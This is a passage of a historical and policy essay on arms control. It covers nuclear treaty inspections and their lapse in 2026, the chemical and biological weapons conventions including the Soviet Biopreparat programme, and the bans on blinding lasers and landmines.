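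In March 1990 a missile left Votkinsk during a quarrel over whether the CargoScan scanner was ready to use. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images showed several centimetres more of the missile than the rules allowed.

By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Some were obsolete, but the Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, and the American total included Pershing IIs that were only a few years old. Both governments had recently spent a great deal on those two types, so the treaty is good evidence against the idea that rivals give up only weapons they no longer want. Both countries could accept the loss, though, because they could still hit the same targets with other nuclear weapons.

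### START and New START

The INF inspections became the model for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), an agreement on long-range weapons that the two governments signed in July 1991. Harahan writes in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that the American inspection agency had 760 people by 1994. Americans stayed at the Votkinsk gate under the new treaty until it expired in December 2009.

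| Treaty | In force | Main limit on each side |
|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers |

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. The treaty dropped the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk but let inspectors choose a deployed missile and count its warheads, which satellites could not do. The host country could cover the warheads first, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

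Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year, and in between they notified each other when they moved a missile or changed its status. An inspector at a base could therefore compare what was there with a recent list. The two sides carried out more than 300 inspections and sent about 25,000 notifications before the system broke down.

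### Why the stockpile fell

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Perkovich puts the peak American stockpile at about 31,000 and the peak Soviet one at about 40,000, though the two peaks were about twenty years apart. The United States and Russia now have roughly 4,000 each for their armed forces. Newspapers often give totals of more than 5,000 each, which include retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled.

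Treaties explain only part of this fall. The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy missiles but let them keep the warheads, and START I limited only long-range weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. These cuts involved no treaty or inspectors. The American stockpile roughly halved between 1990 and 1994, although START I did not take effect until December 1994. The end of the Cold War caused most of this reduction, because it left both governments with thousands of weapons that had no obvious use.

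The treaties more plausibly explain the cuts made before and after. The INF Treaty came two years before the Berlin Wall fell. New START's cuts continued until 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea, when relations between the two governments were poor. Perkovich argues that arms control and good political relations strengthen each other. That is difficult to prove, but it fits the late 1980s better than the view that one simply caused the other. He also notes that the number of deployed weapons has not fallen since 2018.

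### The missile that Washington called a violation

The INF Treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union's successors, but other countries could build as many intermediate-range missiles as they liked. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) described a Russian argument for leaving the treaty so that Russia could deploy these missiles against neighbours such as China and respond to American missile defences in Europe.

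In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said that the missile could not fly as far as 500 kilometres and accused the United States of violations of its own. Pifer (2018), a former American diplomat, suggested in *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* that the Russian military exhibit the missile and explain its characteristics. But the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans had no right to examine the missile.

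The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Trachtenberg blames Russian cheating for the withdrawal. Perkovich agrees that Russia cheated, but adds that cheating can be a sign that the military balance has shifted against one party since it signed, and that an agreement may need adjusting to survive. He also observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them.

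American intelligence detected this violation without inspectors, but the United States found no way to reverse it. Leaving the treaty did little to punish Russia and allowed it to do openly what it had been doing in secret. In April 2024 the United States sent the Philippines launchers for ground-based missiles that the treaty would have banned. That November, about five years after the treaty ended, Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile of the kind that inspectors had watched both sides destroy.

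### New START runs out

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, although the two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked a Russian bomber base two months earlier, so the fear that inspections would reveal targets had some basis, though raising it was also a convenient way to put pressure on the United States.

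Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, but both governments said they would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Trump called New START a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated" and asked for a better one, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, given China's build-up and Russia's short-range weapons. Russia wanted any wider treaty to include Britain and France.

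Russia and the United States still had some contact, and agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore a military channel that had been closed since 2021. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that both sides saw the need for early talks. But when reporters asked him about an informal deal to keep the limits for six months, he replied that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension" (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

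By August there was still no dialogue, and a source told Chernenko that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. On 28 September Peskov said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Russian envoy Gennady Gatilov blamed the expiry of New START on an American wish to use spare nuclear capacity, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. His account is self-serving, but both countries have spare capacity. Each has about 1,700 of its roughly 4,000 warheads deployed on long-range forces, which leaves about 2,300. The 1,700 figure does not show that either country broke the treaty's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Many of the remaining Russian warheads are for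 short-range weapons, but both countries could put more warheads on missiles they already have. They no longer have to report doing this, so outsiders cannot reliably tell whether either has started.

### China's place at the table

China has more than 600 warheads, up from about 200 in 2020, and may have about 1,000 by 2030. It has refused three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia since 2019 because its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. It proposes instead that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Germany in 1912 and the Soviet Union in 1964 also turned down limits that would have kept them behind.

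Xi Jinping met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of all three leaders. He called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons and their destruction. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) points out that this is an old Chinese formula. After about 70 minutes, the leaders agreed to work on reforming the United Nations, refining more fossil fuel and restricting the International Criminal Court, according to El Nuevo Día's *Trump, Xi y Putin mantienen inusuales conversaciones sobre riesgos nucleares* (2026).

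Head Topics' *Trump, Xi, and Putin Hold Historic Trilateral Meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) says that the Russian and Chinese summaries also mentioned a dialogue on reducing nuclear dangers. Abdalla's *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (2026) reports that the next day Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would cut its arsenal. China has therefore attended a summit about nuclear weapons but has not joined any negotiation to limit them.

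A three-way deal would be hard even if everyone wanted one. Perkovich writes that the United States thinks it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and if necessary defeat both. Suppose it therefore wants as many warheads as the two combined, while Russia insists on parity with the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. Planners consider more than warhead counts, and the United States might settle for less. But no set of numbers could satisfy all three countries unless the United States or Russia gave up its demand.

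### Whether the limits lasted

Limits on weapons can last. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, and START I and New START lasted about 15 each. Between them, they survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, several changes of president and the seizure of Crimea.

An alternative explanation, that limits last as long as both sides value them, needs evidence from before a treaty ends. Without it, the explanation can easily become circular, because the end of any treaty can be taken as proof that one side stopped valuing it. There is some earlier evidence for the INF Treaty, since Russians were arguing for withdrawal seven years before Washington made its accusation public. The evidence for New START is mixed. Russia stopped the inspections from resuming but offered to keep the limits, while the United States wanted a different treaty.

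China's weapons contributed to the end of both treaties, although China had signed neither. This is a more specific reason for pessimism than the general claim that limits fail. Two rivals can keep an agreement for decades, but a third country that arms outside it gives each of them a reason to leave. Bringing that country in may be harder than reaching the original agreement.

A limit can also end without starting a race. When START I expired in December 2009, inspections stopped for fourteen months, and neither side used the gap to build up its forces. But the two governments were negotiating New START at the time, and a weaker treaty from 2002 still capped their deployed warheads. In 2026 no treaty caps their warheads, and they are not negotiating one.

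## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors and one without

Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons mostly infect them. Both are harder to recognise than the specific missile American inspectors were looking for at Votkinsk, because ordinary factories and laboratories work with many of the same materials. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and companies now use it to make plastics. Governments have banned both kinds of weapon, but only the chemical ban has inspectors. After signing the biological ban, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

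### The promise that failed at Ypres

In 1899 governments at a peace conference in The Hague drew up a declaration against gas. The ICRC's text of the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* rules out "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It bound the countries that accepted it only in wars with one another. The United States did not accept it. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that new weapons might prove decisive without causing needless suffering.

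On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the declaration technically allowed this, because the gas did not come from projectiles. But better wording would probably not have prevented gas warfare. Britain released chlorine that September, and both sides later fired huge numbers of gas shells, which the declaration plainly covered. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war, about 1% of the military dead.

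Many experts then concluded that gas would remain a weapon of war. The Washington conference that capped battleships in 1922 also had a subcommittee on gas, and its report came very close to the claim that weapons races are inevitable. Its members thought that nobody could supervise research into new gases, and that nobody could restrict manufacture because several gases had growing peacetime uses. They decided that governments might forbid gas attacks on cities but not on soldiers. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history on a disarmament blog, describes the delegates as almost resigned to chemical warfare.

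Some officers and chemists also defended gas as humane. By the official British count, gas injured 180,983 British soldiers and killed at most 6,062 of them, about 3 per cent. Bullets and shrapnel killed a much larger share of those they hit. The Trench adds that these gas figures left out whole categories of victims.

Elihu Root, a former secretary of state on the American delegation, ignored the experts. On the day of their report he proposed a complete ban on using gas in war, and the conference adopted it. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines and did not ratify it. But the 1925 Geneva Protocol repeated the ban and extended it to bacteria.

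The Geneva Protocol banned using these weapons but not making or storing them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that it would not bind them against an enemy who broke it, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. The experts of 1922 were right that governments could not then control manufacture, but that did not rule out controlling use, which can be detected without inspecting factories.

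### Why armies kept their gas in storage

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used gas in China for years. Neither expected its victims to retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, the big European armies all had gas but hardly used it against each other on the battlefield.

Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason. A gas attack is obvious within hours, so a government that broke the rule could expect retaliation against its own soldiers and cities soon afterwards. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to consider drenching German cities with gas, they advised against it, partly because they expected Germany to respond with gas.

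Germany had nerve agents and did not know that the Allies had none. Its chemists had discovered the first, tabun, in 1936, and Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the war. But in 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist who helped run the German programme, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make tabun too, perhaps in larger amounts. Overestimating the enemy encouraged restraint in this case, although it helped to drive the American missile build-up around 1960.

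Gas was also awkward to use. It drifts with the wind and contaminates ground that an advancing army wants to cross. By 1939 soldiers had good masks, but the German army depended on hundreds of thousands of horses, which were much harder to protect.

The role of moral revulsion is harder to assess. Roosevelt detested gas and promised in 1943 that America would not use it first. But revulsion can hardly explain Germany's restraint on the battlefield, since the Nazis were murdering people by the million in gas chambers. The best test would have been a longer war against Japan, which by 1945 could do little to retaliate. General George Marshall, the American army chief, raised the idea of using gas against Japan in May 1945, but the war ended before anyone had to decide.

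The Protocol probably helped by setting a clear line. Lamberth and Scharre compare total bans with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. Britain and Germany at first tried to bomb only military targets, but that restraint collapsed after German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Gas had no permitted use that could go wrong in this way. There was still an accidental release in December 1943, when German bombers sank an American ship carrying mustard bombs at Bari, in Italy, and the leaking gas killed dozens of people. The Allies had brought the bombs only for retaliation, and neither side responded with gas.

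### How chemical inspections work

Deterrence of this kind requires weapons to retaliate with, and the superpowers accumulated tens of thousands of tonnes of them during the Cold War. Giving them up required more than a promise, and in 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty with short-notice inspections that no government could refuse. The Soviets objected, then accepted the principle in August 1987. The United States later had doubts about opening its own secret sites, as it did with missile factories.

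The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose, so a country can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison. The drawback is that a drum of phosgene may be legal in one factory and illegal in another.

Each member must declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and much of its chemical industry. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. The convention sorts the most important chemicals into three schedules by how useful they are for weapons and for business.

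| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Declarations and inspections above set amounts |
| 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, with inspections of larger plants |

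Inspectors also visit plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. They compare the equipment and records with what the country has declared, and look for signs of any Schedule 1 chemicals. They make at most a few hundred of these industry visits a year, so they visit a typical plant only rarely. Companies can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or limiting which records inspectors read. The chemical industry helped work out these rules and mostly supported the treaty. It had good reason to, because countries outside the treaty would face trade restrictions.

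Routine visits cover only declared sites, but a member can request a challenge inspection of any other site on another member's territory. The accused country cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host may take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting it inside the site, but the team can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime. Once inside, the team negotiates with the host over what it may see, an arrangement called "managed access" that is meant to ease the transparency–security trade-off.

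No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. A country that did would probably have to rely on secret intelligence and might expose its source. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government could claim to be innocent and might respond with an awkward request of its own. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it can't be a very strong deterrent after almost thirty years without one.

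The inspectors' record with declared weapons is much better. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American munition. OPCW (2023) reported that this completed the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of declared weapons worldwide. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, so the old rivals accounted for more than nine-tenths of the total. Both finished years late, but inspectors could see them making progress.

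The two governments gave up weapons that had become less useful to them. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old American stockpile in 1985, and by the 1990s both armies had better ways to attack almost any target. But the United States had also started making new nerve-gas shells in 1987, so the treaty did more than confirm a loss of interest in the weapons. Still, it probably would have been much harder to negotiate if generals had valued them as highly as nuclear missiles.

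### Syria and Russia

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin struck suburbs of Damascus and killed more than 1,400 people, by the American estimate. The United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

Inspectors soon found gaps in Syria's account, and President Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using chlorine and, at least a few times, sarin. The Associated Press article *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Assad's government declared 26 locations but that the OPCW suspects about 100 more. If every suspicion proves correct, Syria originally declared only about a fifth of its sites.

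The OPCW detected the cheating. Its joint investigators with the United Nations blamed Assad's forces for several attacks, and Russia ended their investigation with a veto in 2017. The OPCW's members then gave it the power to identify attackers itself. The United States launched missile strikes to punish attacks in 2017 and 2018, and the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. None of this made Assad reveal the rest of his weapons. As with North Korea, inspectors uncovered enough to justify a response, but other governments could not agree on one strong enough to change Assad's mind.

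After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government opened sites that inspectors had never seen, and in May 2026 they found dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July. That October, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* says that Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 documents, but that late payments by members, especially the United States, may force the OPCW to cut back its work there.

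If the charges against it are right, Russia is a more powerful violator. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The OPCW confirmed the chemical but did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russian agents. In 2020 the OPCW found a Novichok-type nerve agent in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings and says it has destroyed all its chemical weapons.

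The evidence from Ukraine concerns a weaker chemical, the tear gas CS, which OPCW laboratories identified in samples from the front in 2024 and 2025. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans armies from using it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers who see gas can't tell what it is and may reply with something worse. In November 2026 Britain endorsed a Ukrainian national report that blamed Russia. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* said the OPCW had found that the report's methods met OPCW standards. Britain also asked the OPCW to identify the culprits independently, so the OPCW itself had still not formally blamed anyone.

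These cases suggest that inspectors probably cannot catch every small programme. Enough Novichok to kill a dissident would fit in a perfume bottle. A stockpile for fighting a war needs factories, bunkers and thousands of shells, and inspectors are not known to have missed one on that scale in any country that let them see its declared stocks destroyed.

### Nixon gives up germs

The United States began making biological weapons during the Second World War. By the late 1960s it had several diseases ready for use against people or crops and had tested how germs spread over large areas of the Pacific. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would give up all biological weapons and restrict its research to defence. The following February he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The military had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

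Nixon renounced biological weapons before any treaty required it and without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Advisers also questioned their military value. Germs take days to make people ill, the weather can ruin an attack, and an epidemic might spread back to the country that started it.

A strategic reason may have mattered more. A rich country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological weapons, but a poor country might use them to threaten American cities cheaply. The United States therefore had an interest in making them disreputable before other countries learned from its work. William Safire, a White House speechwriter, recalled Nixon saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

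Nixon also faced public anger over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and over a 1968 army nerve gas test that had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep in Utah. Giving up biological weapons let him respond to the outcry while keeping chemical weapons, which the army valued more. The decision was an act of restraint, because the biological weapons had worked at least in tests, but it required little sacrifice.

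Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making or storing germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Members can still study diseases and make vaccines.

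The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials knew that they could not verify the ban but accepted this because the United States was giving up the weapons anyway. Demanding inspections would probably have ended the talks, since the Soviet Union was still refusing inspectors for nuclear weapons.

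### The programme behind the drug company

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In 1973, a year after signing the convention, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed drugs and vaccines but secretly made weapons alongside military laboratories. Its scientists tried to make plague and other bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and large factories were ready to produce anthrax in a war. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that the whole Soviet programme involved about 60,000 people.

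In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the laboratory, and the United States raised the matter publicly in 1980, but it had no right to inspect the site. Some respected Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible.

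One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The researchers worked out where each victim had been on 2 April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat could not explain that pattern. The team estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

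Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described how big the programme was. The American and British governments pressed Gorbachev about it in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts cleaned up beforehand and blocked some questions, but the visitors still saw chambers for explosive tests, which made little sense for a vaccine maker. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed and ordered its end. Alibek moved to the United States that year.

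Russia agreed to further visits, but they broke down over how much access each side would give the other. Outsiders never got into Russia's main military laboratories. The State Department now says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Moscow denies.

Because the Biological Weapons Convention had no verification, the Soviet Union was able to run its programme for almost twenty years. This is the clearest known case of a large secret violation continuing under an arms control treaty, and pessimists are right to give it a lot of weight.

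### Did Nixon's decision encourage Moscow?

The timing seems to count against Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat in the same year that the United States finished destroying its stocks, so Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to be the only side with these weapons. A government in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock would want exactly that advantage.

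But Soviet leaders had other motives. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had been warning them that the country was falling behind in genetics, and military money was a good way to catch up. That argument would still have appealed to them, perhaps even more, if America had kept its weapons.

Alibek also wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon. They assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme, as the Soviets had hidden theirs. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found that the work had stopped. If Soviet leaders thought as he did, the prospect of being the only side with germ weapons can't have tempted them, because they would have assumed that the Americans had them too. The situation would then have been closer to a stag hunt in which suspicion prevented cooperation.

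American spies may have made the suspicion worse. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has argued that the FBI used a double agent to convince Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. If so, one part of the American government was undermining the work of another. Nobody knows how much the deception influenced Soviet decisions, because the most important records remain closed.

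On this evidence, the renunciation did not prevent the Soviet expansion, but it probably did not cause it either. The United States could have made its decision more believable by inviting Soviet scientists to inspect the old sites in the early 1970s, though suspicious officials might have dismissed the visits as staged.

The United States also did not restart its biological weapons programme in response to the Soviet build-up. It suspected a violation by 1980 and knew about it by 1990, yet it kept to defensive research. It did resume producing chemical weapons in 1987, citing the Soviet stockpile as a reason. A rival's programme therefore creates pressure to build, but a government with a good substitute can ignore that pressure, as the United States could with its nuclear weapons.

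### How much of the difference inspectors explain

Inspectors deserve some of the credit for the chemical treaty's better record, but governments also finished that treaty under easier conditions, after the Cold War, when Moscow had already accepted inspections of its missiles. If the chemical treaty had been signed in 1972, like the biological treaty, it would probably have had no inspectors either.

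Chemical arsenals are also much easier to find than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of gas to affect a battle, and inspectors can weigh the gas and then watch workers burn it. But germs reproduce, and in ideal conditions a gram of bacteria that double every half hour could grow to about a tonne in ten hours, since twenty doublings multiply it about a million times. Real cultures run out of food and space long before that, but a country could still destroy its whole stock and replace it quickly. Inspectors who counted the stock would therefore learn little about how soon the country could rearm.

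Inspectors might still have caught Biopreparat, because it was far too large to look much like a normal vaccine industry. The 1991 visits support this, though Pasechnik had told the visitors where to look. But Moscow would not have accepted a treaty with such inspections in 1972. The realistic alternative was no treaty, which would have spared the West some false reassurance but left every other country free to build the weapons openly.

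Military value also matters, but it doesn't clearly favour either treaty. Armies had used gas on a large scale and knew its limits. Biological weapons were less certain to work, which made them easy for Nixon to give up, but Soviet planners saw a use for them in an all-out war.

### The inspection plan of 2001 and the talks since

After the discoveries in Russia and Iraq, governments tried to add inspections to the biological treaty. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by 2001 diplomats had a draft of about 210 pages. Under the draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received occasional visits, and faced investigations when others suspected a violation.

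The United States rejected the draft that July. It argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that they could expose drug companies' secrets and American biological defences. Supporters replied that no single visit had to prove guilt. They argued that a cheat would have to keep false records consistent, hide workers and risk an unexpected question, and that a suspicious site could lead to a closer investigation.

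Both sides had a point. Two months later, The New York Times revealed that a Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria, but it showed how easily inspectors might miss a small plant. It also suggested that the US government had defence projects it did not want to explain. An inspector could mistake such work for a weapons programme, and an enemy could learn from it which attacks American defences would not stop.

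Countries other than the United States also stood in the way. China, Iran and several others wanted looser controls on trade in biological equipment, and Russia wanted definitions that might have narrowed the ban. The American refusal let all of them avoid a final decision. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up.

Verification stayed off the agenda for about two decades. In 2022 members created a new working group. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, quotes the group's mandate to consider measures "including possible legally-binding measures". Members gave the group 60 working days, only ten of them for compliance and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. The group failed to finish its report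 in December 2025 and had to add another session.

By August 2026 delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account from Geneva, reports that on the first day they reopened passages they had already settled in private. The Americans questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification, and Iran and Russia had objected to other parts in recent sessions. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports deep disagreement over trade controls, the issue that divided members in 2001.

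Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could collapse without an agreement, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. The draft would set up bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, and another working group on verification, so even adopting the whole draft in December would not give the treaty inspectors.

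## Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

The United States and the Soviet Union had to agree before the chemical and biological weapons treaties could achieve much. In the 1990s, smaller governments and campaign groups began pushing for bans of their own. The great powers eventually accepted a ban on blinding lasers but did not join those on landmines and cluster munitions. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since strained both of the bans they did not join.

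### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some of these beams can accidentally damage an eye. By the 1980s engineers were also building lasers designed to damage eyes. British warships carried one in the Falklands War of 1982 to dazzle attacking pilots. The United States had several programmes, including the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device designed to target enemy gunsights that could burn the retina of anyone looking through them. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was marketing its ZM-87 laser at arms fairs as able to injure eyes at two or three kilometres.

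Sweden and the Red Cross had been calling for a ban on blinding lasers since the 1980s, arguing that surgeons can repair many wounds but not a destroyed retina. The Pentagon resisted, partly because it feared that soldiers would face charges for using ordinary laser rangefinders. Some officers also asked why blinding a soldier was worse than killing him. The usual answer was that the laws of war forbid weapons that cause more suffering than is needed to stop a soldier fighting, and that a blinded soldier stays blind after the war.

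The United States changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October. That same month, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a ban on blinding lasers as Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates weapons one type at a time. China, Russia and the United States have since joined the protocol.

The protocol on blinding lasers prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the ban concerns a laser's intended use rather than a technical feature such as its power, so negotiators did not have to guess how the technology would develop. Armies may still aim lasers at cameras and gunsights, even if they sometimes blind a person by accident, and they may use "dazzlers" that blind people for a moment. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese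 coast guard ship of temporarily blinding its sailors with a laser. The protocol does not forbid making or storing blinding lasers, and it has no inspectors.

Lamberth and Scharre call the ban successful, and no army is known to have gone on to blind enemy soldiers on any scale. The ban may have held because the weapon wasn't much use. Smoke and fog weaken a laser, goggles can block the wavelengths their wearers expect, and a soldier with a clear view of his target can usually shoot it. But two major powers had working devices and one was trying to sell them, so somebody saw a use for a silent weapon that could threaten pilots. The ban is fair evidence that governments don't build every weapon they can, but poor evidence about weapons they think they need. Campaigners still often cite it in talks on autonomous weapons.

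### A landmine treaty without the great powers

Landmines had already been tested in war when the campaign to ban them began. An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, and it can remain dangerous for decades after the soldiers have left. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), six aid and human rights groups founded the campaign in October 1992 after seeing what mines did in the countries where they worked.

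Supporters of a landmine ban first tried the forum that produced the laser protocol. It works by consensus, so any government could block a ban, and in May 1996 governments there agreed only on tighter rules for using mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Only countries that supported that aim could help negotiate the text, though others could observe. The final talks in Oslo also allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

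The United States joined the Oslo talks late and asked for several changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea. The conference refused, and the United States did not sign. If the talks had required consensus, the other governments would have had to accept the exception or leave without a treaty.

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect in March 1999. Members may not use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. Antivehicle mines remain legal, as do mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

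The treaty has no routine inspections. Governments report on their own stocks each year, and the campaign collects public evidence about who is making and using mines. This works better than it would for missiles, because mines leave victims and physical traces, but it can be hard to prove who laid them. In July 2025 several Thai soldiers stepped on mines near the Cambodian border. Thailand accused Cambodia, which also belongs to the treaty, of having just laid them, and four days of fighting followed. Cambodia said the mines were old. A British specialist who looked at photographs thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Thailand requested an explanation through the United Nations, as the treaty allows, but more than a year later The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) still described mine use on the border as unconfirmed.

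Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists 162 members of the Mine Ban Treaty, 94 of which have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. China, India, Russia and the United States are among the 35 countries outside the treaty.

The effect on casualties is harder to measure. Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026) gives about 25,000 casualties a year around 1999 and 3,300 in 2013. The earlier figure looks like a rough estimate, since the campaign recorded only about 9,000 for 1999. The true fall was probably closer to two-thirds than nine-tenths. The number has since risen, to 6,929 in 2025. Half of those people were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty. The totals also include victims of unexploded shells and home-made mines laid by armed groups, so they depend heavily on where people are fighting and are a poor guide to whether members keep their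 promises.

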